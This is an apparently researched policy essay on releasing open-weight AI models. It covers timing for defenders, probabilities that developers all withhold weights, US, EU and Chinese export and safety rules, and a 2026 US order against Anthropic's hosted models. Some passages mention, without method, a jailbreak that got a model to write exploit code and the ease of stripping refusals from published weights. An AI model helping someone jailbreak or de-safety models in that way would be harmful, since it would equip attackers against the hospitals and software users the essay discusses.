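A fix protects users only once they install it, and publishing it can put those who are slow to install it at greater risk. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out the flaw. This used to take scarce expertise, but the Firefox experiments show that models can now do it. The programmer jyn argues that after Z.AI released a cheap version of GLM-5.3, Glasswing was running out of time and the hard part left was deploying the fixes.

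Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, thinks open tools still favour defenders, because a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, who opposes releasing models with dangerous abilities, calls this overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, Papadatos argues, but a hospital cannot. Delangue's argument works well for a browser that updates itself on millions of computers, but badly for an old hospital scanner whose software nobody dares to change.

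Withholding a model also keeps it from most defenders. A small hospital, for example, had little chance of being among Glasswing's first 50 partners. Anthropic widened access in October and organised it into three tiers, but experts quoted in Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* still considered fixing bugs the real bottleneck.

### Defence against an engineered virus

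Amodei thinks biology may favour attackers much more strongly. In his July post he worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, whereas defence would be "a multi-year operational task in the best case". His example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried COVID-19 vaccines into use. A software company can copy a patch to every customer at almost no cost, but a vaccine must be designed, tested, manufactured and injected into billions of people. If open-weight models follow closed ones by half a year, the means of attack will spread long before the vaccine does. Amodei presents this advantage for attackers as a worry that still needs testing.

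The best reply is that the general case for resilience also applies to biology. Vaccines are among the slowest defences, but there are others. DNA suppliers can screen orders, governments can stockpile masks, and laboratories can watch for outbreaks without knowing which virus is coming. Unlike patching, these measures don't have to wait for a model to find the weakness, so governments could have started years ago and don't need a developer to withhold anything first. The materials in Amodei's scenario are also "widely available" only while suppliers sell dangerous DNA without checking the buyer.

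This argument supports building the defences more than it supports relying on them now. The White House's policy on DNA screening takes full effect 11 months after its publication, which is longer than any lag measured for GLM-5.2, and private buyers will still be exempt. Failure would also do more harm than in a cyberattack, because a hospital can restore its records from a backup, but deaths in an epidemic are irreversible.

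The length of the lag in biology is uncertain. AISI warns that its figures for hacking don't carry over to other abilities. In Meta's tests, an open model did better than Muse Spark at one biological task, which suggests that the lag may be very short. But filtering training data works best in biology, so if every developer of a strong open-weight model did it, the lag might become much longer there than in hacking, at least until somebody put the knowledge back.

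### When a delay is worth having

Suppose that defenders need P months to prepare for a dangerous ability, and that an open-weight model acquires it L months after a closed one. If they start preparing as soon as the closed model appears, they are exposed for

P − L months, or not at all if L is at least P.

If defenders start only once the open-weight model is released, they are exposed for the full P months, and the delay has only postponed the danger.

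Suppose the lag is six months and, for illustration, that a browser company needs three months to prepare, a hospital needs 18 months, and a country needs four years to prepare for an engineered virus. The browser company is ready in time, the hospital is exposed for a year instead of 18 months, and the country is exposed for three and a half years instead of four. The delay shortens exposure by six months for the hospital and the country, but by only three for the browser company. A short delay therefore helps defenders who are slow to prepare, but it can't be their main protection. The lag also affects the earlier inequality for when a test is worth running, because the chance of an equivalent release stays low only while the lag lasts.

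Delaying a release helps little against phishing, because the release would add little misuse, and it comes too late against sexual imagery, because models capable of producing it have already spread.

Withholding a model's weights for a few months helps protect software from hacking when its maker gets early access to the model, has staff to fix the flaws it finds and can update users automatically. The delay helps open-source projects much less unless somebody pays for maintainers' time. Hospitals and other organisations with old systems need help installing patches and separating their networks, because without it a delay mostly just postpones break-ins.

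In biology, even a short delay may be worthwhile because each month of exposure could do so much harm. But this depends on the closed model being clearly ahead of what people can already download, and on governments using the time to extend DNA screening to private buyers and stockpile equipment. If governments do neither, withholding a model for six months probably still avoids six months of added risk, but the world will be no better prepared when an equivalent model comes out.

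## Whether release rules can bind every capable developer

A developer that withholds its weights gains time only while every other developer with an equally capable model withholds too. Once one of them publishes its weights, anyone can get a model that capable, so a single developer not bound by a release rule can defeat it.

### The chance that nobody publishes

Suppose n developers each have a model with the same dangerous ability, and each independently withholds the weights with probability p. The chance that all of them withhold is pⁿ.

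| Chance that each developer withholds | Five developers | Ten developers | Twenty developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

If ten developers each withhold dangerous models nine times out of ten, at least one of them will probably publish one. For a 90% chance that all ten withhold, each has to do so about 99% of the time.

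Developers differ in how careful they are, and the least careful one matters most. If nine developers each withhold their weights with probability 0.99 and a tenth does so with probability 0.5, the chance that all ten withhold is 0.46, assuming they decide independently. A law that made the nine perfectly reliable would raise that chance only to 0.50. Persuading the tenth to withhold with probability 0.9 would raise it to 0.82.

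### Why the choices are not independent

The formula assumes that developers decide independently. Developers read the same research, see the same test results and watch one another, so their decisions are likely to be correlated, which can raise the chance that all of them withhold. Suppose that half the time a recent scare makes all ten developers cautious, with p at 0.99, and half the time competition makes them careless, with p at 0.81. The average is still 0.9, but the chance that all ten withhold rises from 0.35 to 0.51 because they tend to be cautious at the same time. If all ten followed the result of a single test, the chance could be as high as 0.9.

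Competition can also make matters worse, because a company that publishes a strong model while everyone else withholds theirs gets all the attention and many of the customers. Honest disagreement has a similar effect. If ten developers each judge the danger for themselves, the public gets the model as soon as the most optimistic developer considers it safe, and that judgement is often mistaken. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse.

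A common rule removes the choice to publish from the developers it binds. If it fully binds six of the ten and the other four each still withhold with probability 0.9, the chance that nobody publishes is 0.66. If it binds nine, the chance is 0.9. But when six developers are bound to withhold, publishing may become more attractive to the other four. If their probability of withholding drops to 0.7, the chance that nobody publishes is 0.24, which is worse than the 0.35 with no rule. The rule does more harm than good once the other four's probability of withholding falls below about 0.77.

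In June 2026, the day after the US Commerce Department's order against two of Anthropic's hosted models, the Chinese company Z.AI released GLM-5.2 under a very permissive licence and advertised that anyone in any country could use it. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen, as Lawfare recounts. Both must have been preparing their releases for some time, so the order can hardly have caused them. The order, which bound only one American company, clearly did little to limit which models people elsewhere could download.

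### How American export rules treat published weights

American export rules generally do not control technology that anyone may obtain and pass on without restriction, because they treat it as published. In January 2025 the Biden administration created an export classification for the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, but it explicitly covered only closed models, as Just Security points out. A company could have needed a licence to send such weights to a single customer abroad, but not to post equally capable weights for the whole world. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the classification, and later abolished it.

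The exception for published material makes sense in a law meant to keep secrets from particular countries, because published material is no longer secret. It is much less suited to preventing misuse, because developers lose control of a model when they publish it.

Khawam thinks export controls can still work after that, but "only at the right chokepoints". The most likely candidates are the chips that developers need to train a model, and the hosting sites and cloud companies that most people use to get a large one.

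### The summer argument over Chinese models

Some administration officials suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open-weight models in the summer of 2026. They mainly wanted to retaliate for alleged distillation, not to prevent misuse, according to MacCarthy (2026) in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "open source is not open season on American IP". Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) calls the more plausible case against open weights a trade argument, and notes that policy writer Dean Ball attributes China's strategy partly to its usual aggressive exporting.

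A restriction based on a trade argument will probably cover the wrong models. It would apply to a harmless Chinese model but not to a dangerous American one. It would also restrict American users, while the Chinese developer could keep publishing for everyone else.

Nvidia and a new lobby group, the Little Tech Association, campaigned against the restrictions. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, agrees with them that banning open models would be a terrible idea. But he thinks their campaign went too far, because it seems to have also helped exempt open-weight models from the voluntary federal review of AI risks. The government has said little about the review, but MacCarthy understands that the exemption covers Chinese models as well as American ones.

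MacCarthy reported in August that Meta intended to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. For the previous version, which it kept closed, Meta had been unable to rule out a high cybersecurity risk before mitigations. Under the exemption, the government might therefore review the closed version but skip Muse Spark 1.2, even though Meta can monitor and withdraw only the closed one.

MacCarthy wants mandatory reviews and a ban on any model that fails. The usual objection is that weights spread around the world within minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding companies. He replies that governments ban guns and child abuse images even though some criminals still get them. He argues that people would need a site like Hugging Face or a cloud company like Amazon to use a banned model, and that American law can reach both.

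He is right about ordinary companies, and probably about many impulsive misusers. But the comparison with guns is weak, because each gun has to be made and delivered, while anyone with a copy of a file can make more. A serious attacker could also find a copy on a foreign site. The argument is stronger for the largest models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that the most capable ones can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity, so many attackers would have to rent it, and a cloud company can refuse a customer. MacCarthy accepts that the hard cases are facilities, companies and customers outside American jurisdiction. Any American licensing rule would also face the unsettled question of whether weights are speech, which Vagle (2026) raises in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*.

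### What the EU's AI Act requires of open-weight developers

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Article 53 gives such companies four basic duties:

- keep technical documentation on the model's training and testing for regulators
- give information to companies that build products on the model
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
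- publish a summary of the training data

A developer is exempt from the first two obligations if it publishes the weights, along with information on the model's architecture and use, under a free and open-source licence. Under Article 54, a developer from outside the EU that does this also doesn't need to appoint a representative there.

These exemptions do not apply to a model that poses systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk once training has taken more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can also designate smaller models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b probably falls below the threshold. Article 55 requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it, including by attacking it as an adversary would. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. Protection against theft matters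 before release but is of little use once anyone can download the weights.

Under the Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross the threshold. Developers can usually predict this before training ends. The Act's preamble says this notice is especially important for models that the developer plans to release as open source, because compliance may be harder to secure after release.

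The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through appointed experts, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's power to fine developers and order models withdrawn is stronger than anything in American law, but developers don't need the Commission's permission to publish. A withdrawal order would not remove copies that people had already downloaded. The threat of a fine should deter a company with European customers, such as Meta or Alibaba, but it might not deter a small laboratory that gives its weights away and has no office, assets or sales in the EU.

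The Act also does little to regulate people who tamper with a published model. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used in the original training. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. The original developer therefore has to anticipate what others will do to the model when evaluating it, and the Act does not specify exactly how hard the evaluators must try.

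### The Chinese draft of October 2026

Most of the capable open-weight models come from China, so the Chinese government's choices probably matter more than those of Washington or Brussels. In July 2026 Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), and the talks also covered unreleased models. Industry participants reportedly warned regulators that tighter controls could slow innovation and adoption abroad (TechRepublic, *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*). Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights later in July, and Z.AI published GLM-5.3's in August.

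On 16 October the Commerce Ministry and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports (商务部, 2026). Exporters need a licence for restricted technologies and may not export prohibited ones. *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (金融界, 2026) reprints in full a Commerce Ministry spokesperson's answers explaining the treatment of AI.

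| How Chinese AI reaches people abroad | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an interface, website or app, or as a light version on the user's device | No control |
| As technology that is already public | No control |
| As a new open-source release of restricted technology | Automatic licence |
| As a restricted model on the developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence |
| As a restricted model on other servers abroad | Export licence |
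| As prohibited technology | No export |

Exempting access through an interface is reasonable if the aim is to prevent misuse, because the developer keeps the weights and can still monitor its customers. That aim makes the treatment of open source harder to explain. A Chinese company that installs a restricted model for a bank in Singapore would have to apply for a licence, even though it would know its customer and could hold the bank to a contract. If the company published the same weights for everybody, it would get a licence almost automatically after filing the form.

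The ministry probably wants to protect valuable technology and keep foreigners using Chinese models at least as much as it wants to stop criminals. The catalogue has long served industrial policy. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*, a translation of the July 2025 version, takes the battery manufacturing technologies added that year as a sign that China is confident it leads the world in them. The new draft also lists 12 solar technologies.

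The ministry nevertheless gives misuse as one of its reasons. The prohibited list includes AI-driven technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and the restricted list includes AI-assisted discovery of software flaws. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026) quotes the spokesperson's warning that such technology could endanger China and humanity if non-state actors obtained it.

The effect on open weights depends mainly on whether a general model that is good at hacking counts as prohibited technology. GLM-5.3 can turn security patches into working attacks. If officials classed a successor under the heading of malicious code, its developer presumably could not publish it. If the heading covers only specialised tools, the successor would probably get an automatic licence. The ministry says that most of the listed technologies have specific technical thresholds, so the classification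 may depend on the details of the annex and how officials apply them.

*China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, describes other prohibited items, including the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure. These categories depend on where a model's data came from and whom the model serves, so a model could fall outside both and still be very useful to a criminal.

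The ministries took comments on the draft until 15 November and had apparently not issued the revised catalogue by the start of December. But since 16 October, a temporary rule has required companies to register before exporting any of the listed technologies. The form mainly covers the exporter, the technology, the recipient, the destination country, the purpose and the price. These details fit a sale better than a public download, which has no particular recipient. The ministry's summary of the form doesn't mention safety tests.

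Registration seems to be quick. DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had completed it by 23 October. MiniMax's registration covers both open release and foreign licensing for some recently released models and some upcoming ones, according to 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* that an account linked to the state broadcaster said AI companies could continue their commercial plans as usual.

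Even so, the government would learn of many releases in advance, and it could later replace the automatic licence with one that officials can refuse. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) reads the draft as a signal that Beijing can stop the flow of open models, although it is not doing so now. CNAS adds that officials without reliable ways to measure dangerous abilities will sometimes draw the line for release in the wrong place, and that an open model that passes by mistake spreads worldwide.

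| | What a developer must do before publishing weights | What the government can do about a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Nothing under export rules; the federal review is voluntary and leaves out open weights | No general power to block publication |
| European Union | Above the threshold, notify the Commission, evaluate the model and reduce systemic risks | Require changes, order withdrawal, impose fines |
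| China | Register listed technologies now; obtain a licence, usually automatic, under the draft | Stop the release by legal or other means |

### What an international test would involve

Amodei's proposal for mandatory testing depends on the tests being global. MacCarthy would make them global by making American safety tests a condition of access to the American market for every model, open or closed, foreign or domestic. This would give Chinese developers a commercial reason to submit to testing. It would also give the American government something to offer in talks with China. Exempting open models would give up that incentive and get nothing in return.

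He thinks an agreement could last if it covered only narrow, technical dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, even while the two countries kept quarrelling about chips. Their police forces already cooperate against child abuse networks and online scams. In September 2026 the two governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Neither involves testing models, but officials could use them to propose common tests.

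Neither government is likely to hand the other its companies' unreleased weights. A workable arrangement might therefore go like this:

1. The governments agree on a short list of dangerous abilities and a limit for each, measured after hostile fine-tuning.
2. Each government tests its own developers' models before publication.
3. It publishes the results with a digital fingerprint of the file it tested, so that anyone can check that the developer released the same weights.
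4. Other governments download the model and repeat the tests.

The last step, checking compliance, would be unusually easy. Weapons inspectors need permission to enter a foreign laboratory, but anyone can examine a published model, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. If a government approved a dangerous model for release, others would soon find out. The model could not be recalled by then, but the prospect of exposure would discourage cheating, and other countries could respond before the next release.

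Foreign testers can work quickly enough to assess a model before its release. The British and American institutes published their assessment of Kimi K3 four days before the weights came out. But they had no access to the weights, so they couldn't test a modified version, and they had no authority to delay the release.

Agreeing on the tests would be harder than running them. Two evaluators came to very different conclusions about the hacking ability of DeepSeek's August model, and governments with companies to protect would have more reason to disagree. A common test also has to cover developers in countries that did not negotiate it. Rio's city government is a modest example, since it built on an existing model, but a company in such a country could publish a far stronger model.

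### Limits on chips

A common test raises p, the chance that each developer withholds a dangerous model, while limits on chips reduce n, the number of developers able to make one. Chips are easier to control than files because they are physical objects and only a few companies can make the best ones. American export controls have so far helped keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead, AsiaOne reports, though Chinese companies are finding ways around them. Just Security accepts that export controls may gain time, but doubts that they can determine who leads in AI while open releases spread progress everywhere.

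Chip limits also give developers a reason to publish. Webster points out that Chinese startups don't have enough chips both to serve all their users and to train their next models. If they give the weights away, other people supply the computing power to run the models. Suppose chip controls cut the number of capable developers from ten to five. If each still withheld its weights with probability 0.9, the chance that nobody published would rise from 0.35 to 0.59. But if the chip shortage lowered that probability to 0.8, the chance would be 0.33, so the controls would not have made publication less likely.

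Hedlin wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority. This would not bind any developer. A good safer model could draw attention and customers away from a less careful developer's release, though attackers would still choose the less careful developer's model.

### China's reasons to restrict releases and to keep publishing

China arguably shares the interest in preventing misuse because misuse could harm it too. Criminals can use a Chinese model against a hospital in Chengdu as easily as against one in Chicago, and an engineered virus would not stop at the border. The October draft would prohibit exports of certain technologies involving pathogens, and the ministry says this would protect human health as well as national security. It also says it wants to work with other countries on the risks of AI spreading and escaping control.

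In July, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for openness and open-source AI, but also for greater awareness of risk and for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster thinks the many people who took the speech as an endorsement of open weights whatever the risk missed the second part of this message. He thinks the government wants both openness and security and has not settled how to balance them. It can certainly stop a Chinese company from publishing, while it is less clear that the American government could stop an American one.

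The case against relying on China is that it gains a lot from open releases. Webster lists worldwide adoption, goodwill, business for Chinese cloud companies, investment and talent for startups, and pressure on the high prices of American rivals. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, sees a repeat of the Chinese company Huawei's expansion in telecommunications. In this account, Chinese companies give the weights away, sell products and services around them, and leave foreign customers dependent. If that is the strategy, China would lose influence as well as sales by pausing releases.

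Some observers expect the Communist Party to restrict open models once dissidents can use them. Webster doubts this because identity checks and surveillance make it hard to reach many Chinese citizens unnoticed, with or without AI. He considers cyberattacks on Chinese interests a more plausible trigger, but notes that the government evidently did not find the risk from DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 unacceptable. All three were well behind the best American models at hacking, so it is still unclear how the government would respond to a model that matched the American ones.

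An agreement therefore looks most achievable on malicious code and pathogens, which the Chinese government already proposes to control and which threaten China directly. The United States would be poorly placed to ask for one while it exempts its own open-weight developers from review. There is so far no public case of Beijing refusing to let a company publish weights because criminals might misuse them. Until there is one, defenders outside China should plan for attackers to use the next strong Chinese model within months of its release.

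## Whether the shift calls for more central gatekeeping or less

Open-weight release removes one kind of central gatekeeping but creates demand for another. A company that publishes a model's weights gives up the power it would have over the users of a closed model. But a rule on releasing weights can fail if a single capable developer ignores it, so a government that wants the rule to work will be tempted to give its enforcers broad authority.

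### Few decisions and no monitoring of users

A company that hosts a model constantly makes judgements about its users. If 100 million people each send ten requests a day, and the company's filter wrongly blocks one harmless request in a thousand, it makes about a million wrong refusals a day. A body that approves releases might examine 20 models a year. It can spend weeks on each, give reasons and listen to the developer's objections, which a filter can't do in the moment it has to judge a request.

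Hosts accept many of these errors on purpose. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the filter is likely to unlock only something harmless. Anthropic made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that it would frustrate honest users.

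Monitoring also takes away some of users' privacy. To catch misuse that builds up over weeks, a host has to keep what its customers type, and a court can order it to hand over those records. Nobody needs to keep such records on people who run published weights. A check at release applies only to the few companies that can afford to train the most capable models.

The decision to release a model's weights is final, which protects users as well as endangering them. Once the weights are public, no company or government can take the model away from a newspaper it dislikes.

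### One decision that binds everybody in advance

Each decision about whether to release a model's weights matters far more than a filter's decision, because refusing a release keeps the weights from everyone, while banning a customer affects only that customer.

A company that hosts a model can wait for evidence of misuse, because it sees what each customer asks for. A licensing body has to decide before the public has used the weights, so it has only test results and a forecast of what attackers would do. If it approves a dangerous model, a disaster may expose the mistake, but nobody will ever see the medicines that people would have developed with a harmless model it refused. Officials get the blame for disasters but rarely for medicines that nobody invented, so they have a reason to refuse too often.

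A licensing body would also have to reach every capable developer. It can't test a model it doesn't know about, so it needs to know who is training one. The obvious way to find out is to require reports from cloud companies and, if that leaves gaps, from the companies that sell chips. Rules for publishing models can therefore expand to cover training them.

Falling costs, which Toner warns about, make this worse. Suppose the first model with some dangerous ability costs $300 million to train, and the cost of matching it falls by two thirds every year. After five years it would cost about $1.2 million, which thousands of organisations could afford. A rule tied to that ability would at first apply to a few giant companies, and later to universities and small businesses too. A rule covering only the most advanced models at any time would stay narrow, but it would let the original ability spread.

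A release rule involves watching far fewer people than a closed service does, but it gives someone much more power over each decision. How good that tradeoff is depends on the design of the rule.

### Five arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Who decides | Over whom | On what grounds | Can anyone reverse the decision? | Who has the full-ability model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed access | The company, sometimes under government orders | Each customer | Identity, requests, company policy | Yes | The company and partners it selects |
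| Licensing of releases | A public body | Every capable developer, and so every possible user | Tests and forecasts of danger | A refusal, but not an approval | After a refusal, the developer and whoever it or the government lets in |
| Mandatory testing against published criteria | The developer, after an outside test | Possible users of its own model | Test results, weighed by the developer | Only before publication | Everyone, if the developer publishes |
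| Built-in safeguards set by a standard | The body that writes the standard | Every developer it covers, and their users | Whether the model lacks the listed knowledge | Only for later models | Nobody, or the developer and vetted customers |
| Free release with outside defences | The developer; then DNA suppliers and others, each for its own service | Possible users of the model; then individual buyers | The developer's own judgement; then the order a buyer places | A refused order, but not a release | Everyone with the hardware to run it |

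Licensing adds to closed access instead of replacing it. A developer that fails to get a licence still owns an expensive model and will probably sell access to it. The public then gets the model on the company's terms, with filters and monitoring. The argument that a release rule spares users from monitoring therefore holds only for models the licensing body approves.

Mandatory testing without a veto concentrates power the least of the three arrangements that add a public check before release, because a biased tester can embarrass a developer but can't stop it from publishing. The drawback is that the tester can't stop a reckless developer from publishing either.

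A standard for built-in safeguards doesn't require anyone to ask permission for a particular model, but it lets whoever writes the list of subjects to remove decide what information published models may contain. The list might begin with methods for making viruses more dangerous, and a later government could add the history of a massacre. In China, every AI service open to the public has to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator, and more than 700 large models had done so by the end of 2025. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, take this as proof that review before release is compatible with a fast-moving industry. They leave aside the content controls in the same system, which are a good reason to keep safety standards short and specific.

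### Who keeps the knowledge that the public model lacks

*Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) describes the debate over openness as one about who controls AI, who benefits from it and who is responsible when it fails. Removing knowledge from a published model affects who benefits, because somebody may still have the complete version.

A developer that filters virology out of its training data has no complete version of the model unless it trains a second one at great expense or restores the knowledge by fine-tuning. If the knowledge is in removable modules, as in GRAM, the developer trains one model and deletes the modules only from the copy it publishes, so a complete version adds almost no expense. This helps vaccine laboratories, which can apply for the complete model. But the developer also keeps abilities that the public lacks, and a government that can require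 the deletion can probably get the complete model too.

People with the complete model have an advantage only while others can't restore the knowledge that was filtered out. If anyone can restore it for $50, a university can do so as easily as an attacker. A filter strong enough to stop attackers would also stop honest outsiders, so as filters improve, it matters more who gets the complete model.

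Closed models already work this way. Anthropic says Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. It offered Fable 5, which has strong safeguards, to the general public, and Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a few trusted partners for defending computer systems.

Access to a complete hacking model needs fairer rules than access to a complete virology model. Few people need a model that can help modify a virus, and governments already limit who may handle the most dangerous pathogens. But almost every organisation has computers to defend, and those without access to the complete model, such as small hospitals and volunteer programmers, often need the most help. A government with the complete model could also use it to break into other people's networks. At a minimum, the developer should publish its criteria for vetted access, and legislators should know which government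 agencies have the model.

### The order of 12 June 2026

The US Commerce Department's order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is the clearest case so far of a government controlling a hosted model. Anthropic released the two models on 9 June. Three days later, the department ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, unless it obtained a licence.

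Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies the letter as an "is informed" notice, which lets the department tell a single company, in confidence and without first consulting the public, that it now needs a licence to export something. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in a few countries, including Russia and China, but applied to foreigners from every country. It didn't say what military-intelligence use the models would serve.

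Because Anthropic couldn't check nationalities on the spot, it disabled both models for everybody. A company that had verified its customers' nationalities in advance could have cut off only foreign users. If governments issue more orders like this one, hosts will have a reason to identify all their users.

The government and Anthropic disagreed about how dangerous Fable 5 was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's account, as told by David Sacks. In that account, a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown that a jailbreak could turn Fable 5 into something like a cyber weapon, and Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic confirms that Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. But it found that every model it tested,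 including weaker ones, could write the same code. Those models included Kimi K2.7, which was made by the Chinese company Moonshot and was not covered by the order.

Access returned in stages, starting on 26 June, when the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* describes them as operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. Thezvi's blog post *The Once And Future Fable #5* noted that more than 100 institutions had Mythos 5 back while the public still had neither Fable 5 nor OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless programming requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

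Anthropic got its models back by negotiating. It also promised to give officials earlier access to future models, computing power for testing and advance copies of its reports on misuse. Some of these commitments may well improve safety. But a company can't easily refuse a government that has just switched off its main product, and a less scrupulous official could ask for something unrelated to safety.

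The legal basis was doubtful. American export law covers the "release" of technology to a foreigner, and someone who uses a hosted model sees its answers but not its weights. Harvard Law Review notes that the Commerce Department had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules, and had said that potential access to a technology is not a release. The department could argue that access amounts to release because a foreign company could use the answers to distill the model. However, under the rules, giving a foreigner in the United States a program's machine-readable code is not an export, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes work out the source code from it. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, a week before the government lifted it.

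Weights fit export law much better because, as Rozenshtein points out, they are the technology itself. But once a developer publishes them, the exception for published material (*§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations) takes them outside the rules. It is less clear whether a letter could stop a developer the day before publication, since the weights would not yet be public.

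Even with a sound legal basis, such an order would not work against published weights, because no company controls every copy of them the way Anthropic controlled Fable 5. Two members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026), but any such switch can work only on computers whose operators the government can command.

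This immunity is valuable to a customer who fears an arbitrary order, but the same legal and practical obstacles would also protect a model that really could help start an epidemic, when an order would be justified.

The order may also have pushed customers towards models that nobody can switch off. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that the Japanese company Sakana advertised a new model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, says many more American companies were discussing open models after the order. The effect is hard to measure because customers were already moving towards open-weight models. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models' share of traffic had risen from under 2% in late 2024 to a majority in 2026. But if arbitrary orders do drive some customers away,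 they move use from hosts that can monitor it to machines that nobody monitors.

### Howard's argument that restriction concentrates power

Long before the June order, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, warned that controlling models for safety could make a few people dangerously powerful. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, was answering a proposal for safety standards and possibly licences for the most advanced models. His argument goes as follows:

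1. A capable model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen, and nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool will never do harm.
2. Anyone who insists on such a guarantee must therefore keep the model itself from the public and offer only a restricted service.
3. People with the full model can do far more than people with the service. They can also use it to build better models, so their lead grows.
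4. Those left out will try to steal the weights, bribe someone who has them, or get a job at a company or agency that controls them.
5. Stopping them from training their own models would eventually require surveillance of ordinary computers.

Howard thinks a licensing board would be "potentially the most powerful group in the world", depending on how far AI progresses. In his view, licensing would be an unnecessary nuisance if AI turns out to be merely useful, but if it becomes the most powerful technology in history, whoever controls access to it could dominate everyone else. He would regulate harmful uses and protect sensitive equipment such as DNA printers, but leave AI development unregulated.

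The third step has held up well. The staff of a leading AI company can use models that outsiders can't, and those models help them build the next ones. The first two steps are weaker. A regulator can ask just whether a model adds a lot to a few extreme dangers, without needing a guarantee against all harm. Howard also argues that developing a model can't be harmful, because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. That may be true of a model on a private server, but a developer who publishes a model gives up any say in how others use it.

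The fifth step depends on what the rule tries to control. Howard pointed out in 2023 that volunteers could pool their gaming computers to train a model, so limits on large data centres would not be enough. Pooled home computers would struggle to compete at the frontier today, when the largest cloud companies are spending about $725 billion a year on AI infrastructure, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. A rule about frontier models can therefore leave home computers unregulated, but a rule meant to keep an older ability from ever spreading would have to cover them.

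Open weights may also do less to spread power than Howard hopes, because they strengthen those with the most chips too. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and a university has 100, and that the work each can do with AI equals its number of chips times the quality of its model. If the company's private model is twice as good as the university's, the company can do 2,000 times as much. If it publishes the model, it can still do 1,000 times as much. The company can also use every improvement that smaller developers publish while keeping its own private.

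Howard fears a feudal world in which "the most valuable commodity, compute, is owned by an elite few", and he expects attempts at control to bring it about. The price of chips could also concentrate compute in a few hands, even without a licensing board.

Open weights still have some value as a check on power despite this reply. A hospital that wants to summarise patients' records needs one good model and a few chips. It gains little from closing the gap with Google, but it does gain from a model that no supplier can withdraw or make more expensive. Open weights are much better at giving people independence from a supplier than at making them equal to it. Microsoft makes this more modest case for independence in its open letter, when it promises Americans greater control over the technology they rely on.

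### How to limit a body that approves releases

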